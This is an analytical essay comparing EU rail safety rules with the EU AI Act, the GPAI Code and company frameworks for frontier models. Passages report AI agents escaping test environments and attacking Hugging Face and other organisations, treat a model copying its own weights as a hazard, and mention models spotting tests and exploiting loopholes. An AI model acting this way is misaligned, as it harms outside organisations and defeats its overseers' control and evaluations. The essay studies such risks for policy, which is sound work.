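CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard supporting the Act, on 12 July 2026. According to the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It is meant for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

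Three further standards were drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, was planned for publication on 30 May 2027, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, on 12 January 2027. The cybersecurity draft looks the most useful from a rail point of view. It is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves a given aim concerning vulnerabilities. An assessor could use these criteria to check the safeguard itself as well as the company's procedures.

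These standards are for providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. The supplier of a hiring tool built on a frontier model could rely on them, but the model developer's duties are in a different part of the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

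The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Office had asked the largest companies what measures they had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored the models after release.

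By then the Commission had a more urgent subject, AI agents that had broken out of test environments. These agents are models that act on their own through software tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such breakouts during the summer. In the OpenAI case, more than 700 agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's model attacked three organisations. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

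The Commission is planning formal proceedings, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though the decision could slip to January 2027. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is studying the replies. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models still in the laboratory. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Companies may contest this reading in court.

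Both companies have signed the GPAI Code, but the AI Office has not treated their signatures as settling the matter and is still asking what they did. That is sensible given what the Code contains. No decision has yet shown how much weight adherence to the Code will carry in a dispute. A developer that cited it as grounds for accepting a risk would be relying on a text whose supervisor is still asking basic questions.

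### ISO, NIST and the companies' own frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, audits and continual improvement. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it, so recognition is no obstacle. But the certificate applies to the organisation and doesn't require a particular model to reach any level of safety, so two certified companies could release models with entirely different safeguards against misuse.

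The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, also dates from 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST deliberately left users to decide how much risk to tolerate. In 2024 it added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. The profile helps a team starting a hazard record, but a company can choose from it freely, and NIST does not claim that any selection makes a risk acceptable.

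The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves are more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, and so closer in content to a rail code. They often name a dangerous capability, such as significant help with biological weapons, and describe the safeguards the company will put in place when a model reaches it.

Companies' own frameworks are weakest on recognition, because they cannot supply the outside judgement of tolerable risk that a rail code provides. The GPAI Code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but this does not amount to approval. Point 2.3.2 would still let a developer use its framework if the assessment body accepted the justification, but the assessor would have to examine the reasoning from the beginning, so this would save little work. The frameworks also lack a good record. CSET, summarising reviews published by mid-2025,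 reported that companies had almost universally left acceptable risk thresholds undefined. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The table sets out how each document compares with what a rail assessor would look for.

| Document | Specific hazards it controls | Who recognises it | Record of success |
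|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code, safety measures | Names four risks but leaves the choice of safeguards to the signatory | The Commission, the AI Board and 22 signatories | None yet |
| GPAI Code, security measures | Theft of model weights, with listed safeguards | The same | Long for ordinary computer security, short for measures specific to AI |
| EN 18286 | None, as it covers quality management | CEN, CENELEC and the Commission | None yet |
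| Draft European standards | Vulnerabilities to attack, in the cybersecurity draft | Nobody formally while they are drafts | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None, as it covers the organisation | Standards bodies and certifiers worldwide | Certified organisations, but no link to fewer harms |
| NIST framework | Lists risks and suggests actions | Many organisations, voluntarily | No demonstrated link to fewer harms |
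| Company frameworks | A few dangerous capabilities, with planned safeguards | The company that wrote the framework | Thresholds largely undefined in mid-2025 |

### Process rules and proven safeguards

Most of these documents prescribe a process in which a company assesses risks, assigns responsibility, tests, documents and reviews. The codes in the earlier rail examples instead prescribe a safeguard, such as encryption for the radio link or a minimum impact strength for a bridge support.

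When a rule prescribes a safeguard, the assessor checks that it is present and correctly built, and relies on the industry's existing engineering knowledge to conclude that the risk is low. When a rule prescribes a process, the assessor can confirm that the company took every step, but the company may still have reached the wrong conclusion. Process rules are useful because they make a company less likely to forget something obvious, but following them does not by itself show that a hazard is under control.

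The CSM-RA is a process rule. Following it does not by itself show that a train is safe, since the maker must also satisfy one of the three routes for each hazard. The safety part of the GPAI Code corresponds to the CSM-RA as a whole, rather than to a "code of practice" in the rail sense, despite the shared name.

Rail accepts some process rules as codes, notably its standards for developing software. The regulation's definition allows this because it requires only that the rules can control a specific hazard "when correctly applied". An AI process standard could therefore qualify one day, but its supporters would need evidence that developers who follow it produce models in which a named hazard rarely leads to harm. So far nobody has this evidence for frontier models.

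A code could also prescribe safeguards against misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The drafters would have to say how strong the filter must be and how to test it. They would also need reason to believe that a filter that passes the test will keep working once users look for ways around it. There is better reason to trust encryption, because attackers have studied it for decades and its strength does not depend on keeping its design secret. There is not yet a comparable basis for trusting filters and refusal training.

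### Theft of model weights

The security part of the GPAI Code is a list of safeguards. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, control access to those devices, and raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. They must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. They must also review who has access at least every six months, require multi-factor authentication, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and run a team to respond to attacks.

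The code's rule for departing from its measures also resembles the rail one. A signatory that does not adopt a listed measure must adopt another that achieves the same objective. The rail rule is slightly stricter, since the proposer must demonstrate at least the same level of safety.

The next table splits the theft of weights into narrower hazards and applies the rail conditions to each. The judgements in the last column follow from the wording of the two texts.

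| Hazard | Main safeguards in the GPAI Code | Could a proposer rely on them as a code? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group copies the weights from a storage device | Register of copies, access control, alerts, encryption | Probably, if the group is no stronger than the one the GPAI Code describes |
| Someone intercepts the weights during a transfer | Encryption with securely stored keys | Probably, as this is an ordinary problem of computer security |
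| An employee with access leaks the weights | Background checks, few people with access, training, integrity tests | Partly, because a trusted person can still act |
| The model copies its own weights out of the company | Isolated environments ("sandboxes") for running the model | Not yet, given the escapes in 2026 |
| A state intelligence service steals the weights | None fixed, as the signatory decides whether to defend against states | No |

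At a minimum, signatories must defend against a criminal group, defined as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a hostile operation and already have the tools for major cyber-attacks, but have no access to the company. Signatories must also consider insiders and any other attackers they expect. They largely decide how far to go beyond the minimum. A developer that expects a foreign state to want its weights would need grounds from outside the code for accepting that risk.

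The row on self-copying needs some caution, because the reported incidents concern agents that reached other organisations' systems, and neither ECO nor Bloomberg mentions a model taking its own weights with it. Still, the signatories' defence against self-copying is to isolate the model, and isolation failed in these incidents. Under the rail rules, successful use in similar cases shows that a code is relevant, so failure in similar cases should at least make an assessor ask which kind of isolation the developer means.

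Two exceptions also limit what the security measures can settle. A signatory need not apply them to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public. This is reasonable if the concern is what a thief could do with the stolen copy, since the thief could download a more capable model instead. The measures also stop applying when the developer publishes the weights itself. Publication removes the hazard of theft but makes every hazard that security was limiting harder to control.

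Within these limits, a developer could probably list the security measures in its hazard record as protection against ordinary theft by outsiders, and an assessor could inspect them. The measures would not reduce the risk that a customer uses the model through its normal interface to plan an attack.

### The case for codes and the problem of lag

Even an incomplete code can do some good. When companies decide for themselves what to test, some test very little, and commercial pressure favours early release. CSET regards the safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice, partly because a company has to define its acceptance criteria before it knows whether a particular model meets them. CSET leaves open how much the chapter will influence practice outside Europe. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers are unlikely to build a separate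 one for the EU, so the chapter could also affect models released elsewhere. But developers can also decline to sign the code and comply with the Act in their own way.

Codes also make review easier. An assessor who knows the listed security measures can check them one by one and use the same list for the next company. A custom argument takes longer to understand and may be impossible to compare with a competitor's. This matters for a regulator with a few dozen evaluators. A shared rule also lets the industry record its mistakes. If one company's isolated environment fails, the drafters can change the requirement for everyone.

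Rail standards have often improved in response to incidents. Jovicic observed that where no rule addressed a problem, companies tended to wait for an incident and then add a rule. He meant this as a criticism, because companies are supposed to use the CSM-RA to find hazards beforehand. The objection is serious for a frontier model, since the first incident with a biological weapon could be the one that the rule should have prevented.

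The other objection is that codes take too long to write. The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023, and the first one appeared three years later. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason why the compliance burden was heavier than expected. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

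To work faster, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they might skip the formal vote on a draft after a positive round of consultation, and leave any comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time but weakens the agreement that makes a code "widely recognised". The European Ombudsman has also questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the standards process is.

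The GPAI Code took only about nine months to draft, but it too can fall behind. When its chairs finished it, they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. They suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, starting in mid-2027, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Developers release new models much more often than every two years.

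In many places, the code requires measures that are "at least state-of-the-art" instead of naming a technique. This keeps the text current without a revision, but the signatory has to work out what the state of the art is and the assessor has to check that judgment, so the code saves much less work. A rule that names a technique is easy to check but goes out of date. Drafters can choose between these drawbacks for each hazard, but they cannot avoid both.

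Lag is less of a problem for weight theft. Encryption protects a file in the same way whatever the model inside it can do, so a new release does not immediately make the rule obsolete. The rule still needs revision, mainly because attackers change. A more valuable model may attract stronger thieves, and thieves may get help from AI. A misuse filter has to keep up with the model as well as the attackers, because a new model may understand requests, or give help, in ways the filter's designers did not foresee.

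## Can an earlier model serve as the reference system for a new one?

Since no code of practice covers the weapons hazard, the developer could try to show that its new model is as safe as an older one. The obvious candidate is usually its previous model. Under the rail rules, the comparison works only if the older system has proved safe in service and closely resembles the new one. For frontier models, these conditions conflict. The previous model is similar but has been in use for only weeks, while a model with a long record can do much less than the new one.

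### The rail conditions

The European Commission set four conditions for a reference system in point 2.4.2 of the annex. Past use must already have shown that the system's safety level is acceptable, so that it would still qualify for approval in the Member State where the proposer plans the change. The system must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new one, and work under similar operational conditions and in a similar environment.

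The wording on approval means that the reference system must meet present standards. Jovicic (2009), in *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation*, points out that a reference system may use outdated technology, so its safety performance is no longer good enough for a new system. A clean service record would not make such a system a valid reference. The guide covers the 2009 regulation, but the current conditions are almost the same.

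If the older system meets the conditions, the proposer need not analyse the hazards it covers any further. The proposer can take safety requirements from the older system's safety analyses or service record and enter them in the hazard record. The proposer can also limit hazard identification to checking that the reference system is relevant and listing where the new system deviates from it.

If the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer can still show that it is at least as safe, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. If the proposer cannot show this, it has to use a code of practice or an estimate to find additional safety measures for the deviations. Jovicic notes that even proving equal safety may need an explicit estimate, so the comparison can save less work than expected.

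In the signalling project, the experts could see where the track loop and the radio link differed because they knew how both worked. An AI developer can list what it changed in making a new model, such as more training data, longer training or a new tool, but it cannot tell from the list what the model will do differently. Every weight can differ between the two models, and engineers generally cannot identify which differences matter for the weapons hazard. The developer has to find the deviations by testing, and the assessment will omit any that the tests miss.

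### Safe reference models in the GPAI Code

The closest AI rule to rail's reference system is Appendix 2 of the GPAI Code's safety chapter. It lets a signatory classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The signatory makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for weapons risks but not for cyber-attacks. The comparison is between specific versions of the models, and adding a tool or weakening the safeguards counts as making a different version.

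An older model may serve as the safe reference model for a risk if it meets three criteria:

1. It went on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety measures. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for any model on which the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
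3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Propensities are a model's tendencies, for example to deceive. Affordances are what the model has to work with in its setting, such as tools and computing power.

The new model may count as similarly safe or safer for that risk on three further criteria:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which this risk leads to harm.
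2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks (standard tests) of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

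The signatory must also add a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If a model qualifies, the signatory does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators before release or publish a summary of its report on the model. After release, it does not have to give such evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also does not have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months.

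Under the GPAI Code, a signatory that uses an earlier model as its reference still has to identify and estimate the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. Most of what it can skip is outside scrutiny. In rail, a valid reference system frees the proposer from analysing the hazard further, but an independent assessment body still checks the comparison. The Code's approach seems the wrong way round, because an outsider ought to check a company's own judgement that its new model resembles its old one.

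METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests how a developer might apply the appendix. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as the policy of an imaginary company and does not present it as ideal. For the risks in question, the company would run lighter tests to confirm that a new model stays within known bounds, and would cut back external evaluation, monitoring and reporting. It would still watch for unexpected behaviour and fully assess every other risk. It would also look for differences in architecture and deployment, which are not explicitly part of the Code's third criterion for new models.

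### The two rules side by side

The table compares the wording of the two rules.

| Rail (point 2.4) | GPAI Code (Appendix 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The reference system has proved in use that its safety is acceptable | The reference model predates the chapter, or it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has the report | The Code asks for no period of use |
| It would still qualify for approval | There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable | Rail looks for a positive answer under current rules, the Code for an absence of contrary evidence |
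| It has similar functions and interfaces | There is no materially different scenario, no higher benchmark score and no known difference that would materially raise the risk | The Code compares abilities and tendencies, not purposes |
| It works under similar operational conditions | No separate criterion | A change in users or uses matters only if the signatory foresees a new scenario or a higher risk |
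| It works in a similar environment | No separate criterion | The same |
| No condition about information | The signatory has sufficient visibility into the reference model | The Code is more explicit |
| A system that deviates must reach at least the same safety level | The signatory may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk | Rail allows no tolerance on paper |
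| No rule for a reference system that later proves unsafe | The signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped | The Code is more explicit |

The largest gap is that no period of use is required. A company could finish the full assessment of a model, send the report to the AI Office, release the model, and cite it as the reference for another model the following week. The AI Office only has to receive the report, so a lack of objection does not mean approval. Models from before July 2025 did not even need the Code's assessment, so the drafters' examples of the most advanced models of that time, such as OpenAI's o3, could serve as reference models if they meet the other criteria.

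The lack of conditions on use also matters. Suppose a developer sells a model to a few vetted laboratories and later offers an equally capable one to the public. The benchmark scores would be the same, but the public model would reach people the vetting had excluded. A careful signatory would treat this as a new scenario, but the rail rules would require the proposer to compare the operational conditions even if nobody had thought of a scenario.

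### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Outside Appendix 2, developers compare their models with many other things. Ziosi and colleagues list a company's own previous model, competitors' models, human performance (as when an automated train is compared with a human driver) and earlier states of the world. The difference between a model's risk and the risk of the chosen baseline is usually called marginal risk.

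Ziosi and colleagues see a precedent in GAMAB, a European transport principle named from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Unlike most uses of marginal risk, the rail route requires the reference system itself to be acceptably safe. A developer can calculate marginal risk from any baseline, including one that nobody has ever judged acceptable.

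Under its safety framework, Microsoft considers, among other things, how much a model adds to the tools people can already get, including models with published weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. If a less careful competitor publishes a dangerous model, Microsoft's next model adds less to what is available and so looks safer, although the model itself is no different.

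Marginal risk is still a sensible basis for some decisions. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one may prevent little harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this case for models with published weights, and the GPAI Code similarly waives its security measures for models less capable than a downloadable one. But the argument assumes that the attacker treats the two models as interchangeable. A second model may be easier to use, come with weaker safeguards or reach more people. The framework also notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow.

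In rail terms, this is an argument about consequences, and the proposer would have to make it in an explicit estimate. An infrastructure manager could not justify a weak bridge by pointing to another company's weak bridge, unless the other bridge would still qualify for approval.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a fixed baseline, which is the risk of a scenario without any language model. Analysts estimate this baseline from historical rates, case studies and expert advice, and then estimate how much risk language models add. This would work for the weapons hazard, because people have tried to build such weapons without AI. It works less well for loss of control over a model, because that hazard doesn't exist without the model and so has no baseline to compare against.

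### Comparisons in the 2026 system cards

With most new models, developers publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what risks they found. Anthropic's cards from the summer of 2026 rely heavily on comparisons between models. Anthropic (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.8 against Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares that model with the company's larger ones, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5. These comparisons are part of assessments under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

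| New model | Date of card | Compared with | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Does not advance the capability frontier; catastrophic risks "remain low" with current safeguards |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Opus-class and Mythos-class models, and earlier Sonnet models | Does not advance the frontier; "very low" alignment risk, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
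| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Fable 5, the most capable general-access model | Not more capable overall; no new concerning alignment properties |

The reasoning about Opus 5 resembles that in Appendix 2. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions). It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying tendencies.

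The result depends on which older model the developer picks. Sonnet 5 looks like a case for the reference route when compared with Anthropic's larger models, but it fails against earlier Sonnets because Anthropic rates its alignment risk as higher than theirs. A rail proposer that chose the earlier Sonnets would have to find additional safety measures for the difference or justify it by another route. The same applies to Opus 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic rates as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in *Claude Opus 5* by the blogger thezvi. Rail law also lets the proposer choose the reference system, but each candidate has to satisfy all four conditions, and an assessment body checks the result.

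Equal test scores are weaker evidence than they seem. thezvi objects that a competent user would have corrected some of Opus 5's failures in experiments, such as sitting idle for eight hours during a 24-hour study. A new model can therefore score below its predecessor because the testers used it badly. Models can also distort the comparison, since frontier models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The GPAI Code requires signatories to guard against both problems, but the comparison in Appendix 2 relies on lightweight benchmarks, which are the easiest tests to run and probably the easiest to get wrong.

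The thresholds can also change between models. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic raised one of its capability thresholds in that card while describing the change as a clarification. A model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one. The post also notes that Anthropic added two ways in which the model could cause harm that it had not listed for Mythos Preview, one of them undermining research at other AI laboratories. If these are materially different scenarios, Opus 4.8 could not count as similarly safe to Mythos Preview for loss of control under Appendix 2, however close their scores. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have posed the same dangers without Anthropic having thought of them. Its assessment would then have been incomplete, and Mythos Preview would be a weaker reference.

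### Proven in use after eight weeks

Opus 5 is an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and their cards are 57 days apart. If Anthropic wanted to use Opus 4.8 as the reference system, it could cite about eight weeks of public use.

Whether eight weeks is enough depends on the hazard. A popular model answers so many questions in that time that a common, visible fault, such as inventing sources, would show up quickly, but a rare catastrophe would not. If such events happen at a constant average rate, 57 days without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 19 days. The acceptable rate of biological attacks is far lower than that, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the model is safe in this respect. As with the footbridges, the developer would also need engineering evidence, and it has much less of that than a bridge builder does.

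The record also has to be complete, but AI records are incomplete. A developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack, and after the breakouts of 2026 even the European Commission lacked an overall view of the incidents.

Waiting longer would not solve the problem. A rail company can wait a decade for evidence about a type of brake and then build nearly the same brake again. Two years of good service would give a frontier developer more evidence about its old model, but developers release a new model mainly because it can do things the old one could not, and the evidence would not cover those.

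### Would the predecessor still qualify?

The rail condition on approval has no direct equivalent for AI, because no European authority approves a model before release. The closest equivalent is whether the developer would still find the older model acceptable if it assessed that model with current tests and knowledge.

The breakouts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from their test environments are the best reason to ask whether an earlier model can serve as a reference system. If a developer proposed one of the models involved as the reference for a new one, it would have to explain why the incident did not give "reasonable grounds" to doubt the older model's safety.

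Under the GPAI Code, an incident with one model can be a reason to update the reports on others. The Code's examples of grounds for a signatory to update its report include serious incidents and near misses involving "the model or a similar model". Its definition of a similar model includes safe reference models, models that qualified by comparison with them, and any model that seems materially similar based on public or private information, which could include a competitor's. After the attack on Hugging Face, other developers with similar agents may therefore also have had reason to review their own reports.

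The incidents are evidence that these agents could go beyond the limits their operators set, which is the hazard in question. A developer could object, with some justification, that the incidents happened in tests, whereas the rail conditions concern a system in operation. The developer would still need to identify what prevents the same behaviour in ordinary use, which might be tighter permissions or human approval of each step. That measure would then become a safety requirement for the new model too.

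An incident of this kind is relevant to loss of control and cyber-attacks, but hardly to whether the model helps someone make a biological weapon. The older model could still serve as a reference for the biological weapons hazard if its record on that hazard were good enough.

Even without an incident, the older model may stop qualifying as a reference system. Since its release, users may have found new ways around its refusals, or researchers may have found better tests that reveal abilities the original assessment missed. In rail, an old system tends to fall short because newer technology is safer, but an older AI model often poses less risk of misuse because it can do less. The older model may therefore be acceptable today because it lacks the abilities that make the new one hard to accept.

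### Small increases that add up

Suppose each new model is accepted with 5% more risk than the one before it. After *n* generations, the risk is 1.05 to the power *n* times the original. The tenth successor therefore carries about 63% more risk than the first model (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single comparison showed an increase of more than 5%. After 15 generations, the risk has more than doubled. With a tolerance of 10%, ten generations would multiply it by about 2.6. At one generation every eight weeks, ten generations take roughly a year and a half.

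The 5% is only an illustration. Appendix 2 gives no figure and refers only to a "negligible margin of error" and to increases that are not "material". Its benchmark tolerance also applies to test scores, and a small rise in a score could mean a large rise in risk if the model can now complete a step that had stopped attackers before. The calculation still shows that the risk grows because the reference changes. If the developer compared every new model with the first one, the total increase could never exceed 5%.

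Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. They add that companies use different baselines and compare themselves with one another, which may worsen the problem and create a false sense of safety.

Published assessments already contain small steps of this kind. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi judges OpenAI's model of that name to be similar in alignment to its predecessors, with "some small additional risk" from its better ability to act on its own. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". It later rated the risk from Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 "very low" too, but noted each time that it was higher than for certain earlier models. These ratings may not cover exactly the same dangers, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the label "very low"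 can stay the same while the risk rises, and readers cannot tell by how much.

Rail has three safeguards against drift. First, a system that deviates from its reference must be at least as safe, so the rules allow no small losses of safety that could add up. Second, the reference must still qualify for approval, so a new system is never judged only against the one before it. Third, Jovicic explains that a proposer must add up the changes since the system's last safety acceptance, counting only those that contribute to the same hazard. For an AI model, three updates that each made it slightly better at planning laboratory work would count together for the weapons hazard, while a change in its tone would not.

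These safeguards have gaps. The count starts again after each acceptance, and Jovicic notes that the assessment body does not have to check the proposer's decision on whether a change is significant. His guide also accepts numerical risk estimates that are accurate to within a factor of ten, which is too imprecise to detect an increase of 5%. The rail rules do better than a chain of model comparisons mainly because an authority's current requirements provide a fixed standard outside the chain.

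The wording of Appendix 2 provides a partial safeguard. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that qualified as similarly safe has skipped parts of it, so on the natural reading it cannot become the reference for the next one. A company could then not approve a long series of models by comparing each with the last. The Code does not make this explicit, however, and a signatory might argue that its model completed every step that applied to it. A company can also renew its reference model with each full assessment, so risk could still rise from one full assessment to the next, within the limits of the systemic risk tiers the company has set for itself.

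The six-month rule leaves another gap. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to replace it or complete the work it skipped. At one release every eight weeks, three more models could come out in that time. The signatory must still restrict or withdraw a model sooner if it finds the model's own risks unacceptable, but it is less likely to find this without the outside evaluations it skipped.

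### Minor updates and smaller models

Defenders of the route could reply that it is meant for an update that corrects a fault, or for a smaller and cheaper model that does less than one already on the market, and not for a leap in capability. Repeating the full assessment for each of these would take evaluators' time away from the most capable models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends simplified evaluation for models with published weights that are well below the frontier, and the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for those that exceed it.

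The reply is largely right, but a smaller model is not always safer. A cheap model can run in far more places, and some people will give it work that they would never have paid a larger model to do. Sonnet 5 did not advance Anthropic's frontier, but its alignment risk was higher than that of earlier Sonnets.

Using an earlier model as the reference system probably works best for a single deployment. A hospital that replaces the model behind its discharge letters keeps the same purpose, patient records and reviewing doctors. If the doctors have recorded their corrections for a year, the hospital knows how often the old model left out an allergy, and such mistakes are frequent enough to count. The hospital can then run both models on the same cases and reject the new one if it does worse.

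The developer of a new frontier model can use its predecessor in a more limited way. The rail rules allow a proposer to derive safety requirements from an older system's analyses, and Jovicic confirms that these remain usable when the new system differs from the old one. For the weapons hazard, the developer could require the new model's filters to stop at least every attack that the old filters stopped. This minimum is useful but does not cover the help that only the new model can give. The developer has no older system to compare with for that part of the hazard, so it has to estimate the risk.

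## Can the risks of a frontier model be estimated well enough?

The developer has to estimate the risk explicitly because there is no code of practice for the weapons hazard and no older system to compare the model with. Analysts have published such estimates for cyber-attacks and biological weapons. These estimates can help a developer choose safeguards, but their ranges are too wide to show that the risk from a highly capable model is below a strict limit. The risk of losing control of a model is even harder to quantify.

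### From a test score to a probability

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. The analyst builds a scenario that traces the steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimates how likely the steps are and how severe the harm would be. A test score is only an input to risk modelling. If an AI model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, nobody can tell from that score alone how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do.

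This way of estimating risk comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. For the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how well this method applies to AI. Nuclear engineers can largely specify in advance how a plant might fail. This is harder for a general-purpose model because it works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its errors may not look like errors.

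One of the most detailed attempts so far concerns cyber-attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state espionage. For each one they multiplied four factors:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

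The analysts split the probability of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, an attacker might have to get into the network, then gain higher privileges, then encrypt the files. The analysts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

They began with attackers who make little or no use of AI, for whom they had threat reports and past cases. To account for AI, they used two sets of tests: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts then judged, for example, how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete a particular step with an AI model that could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty. They had to rely entirely on judgement for this because no data connect the puzzles to the attacks.

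Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, so the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the others, the team simulated experts by prompting the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

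A computer then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the total.

The ranges affect the average as well as the spread. For quantities without a natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert's best guess is 20 attackers, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 160, the mean is about 42, more than twice the best guess. An expert who is unsure about the worst case can therefore raise the estimated risk considerably without changing the best guess.

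### Results for cyber-attacks and epidemics

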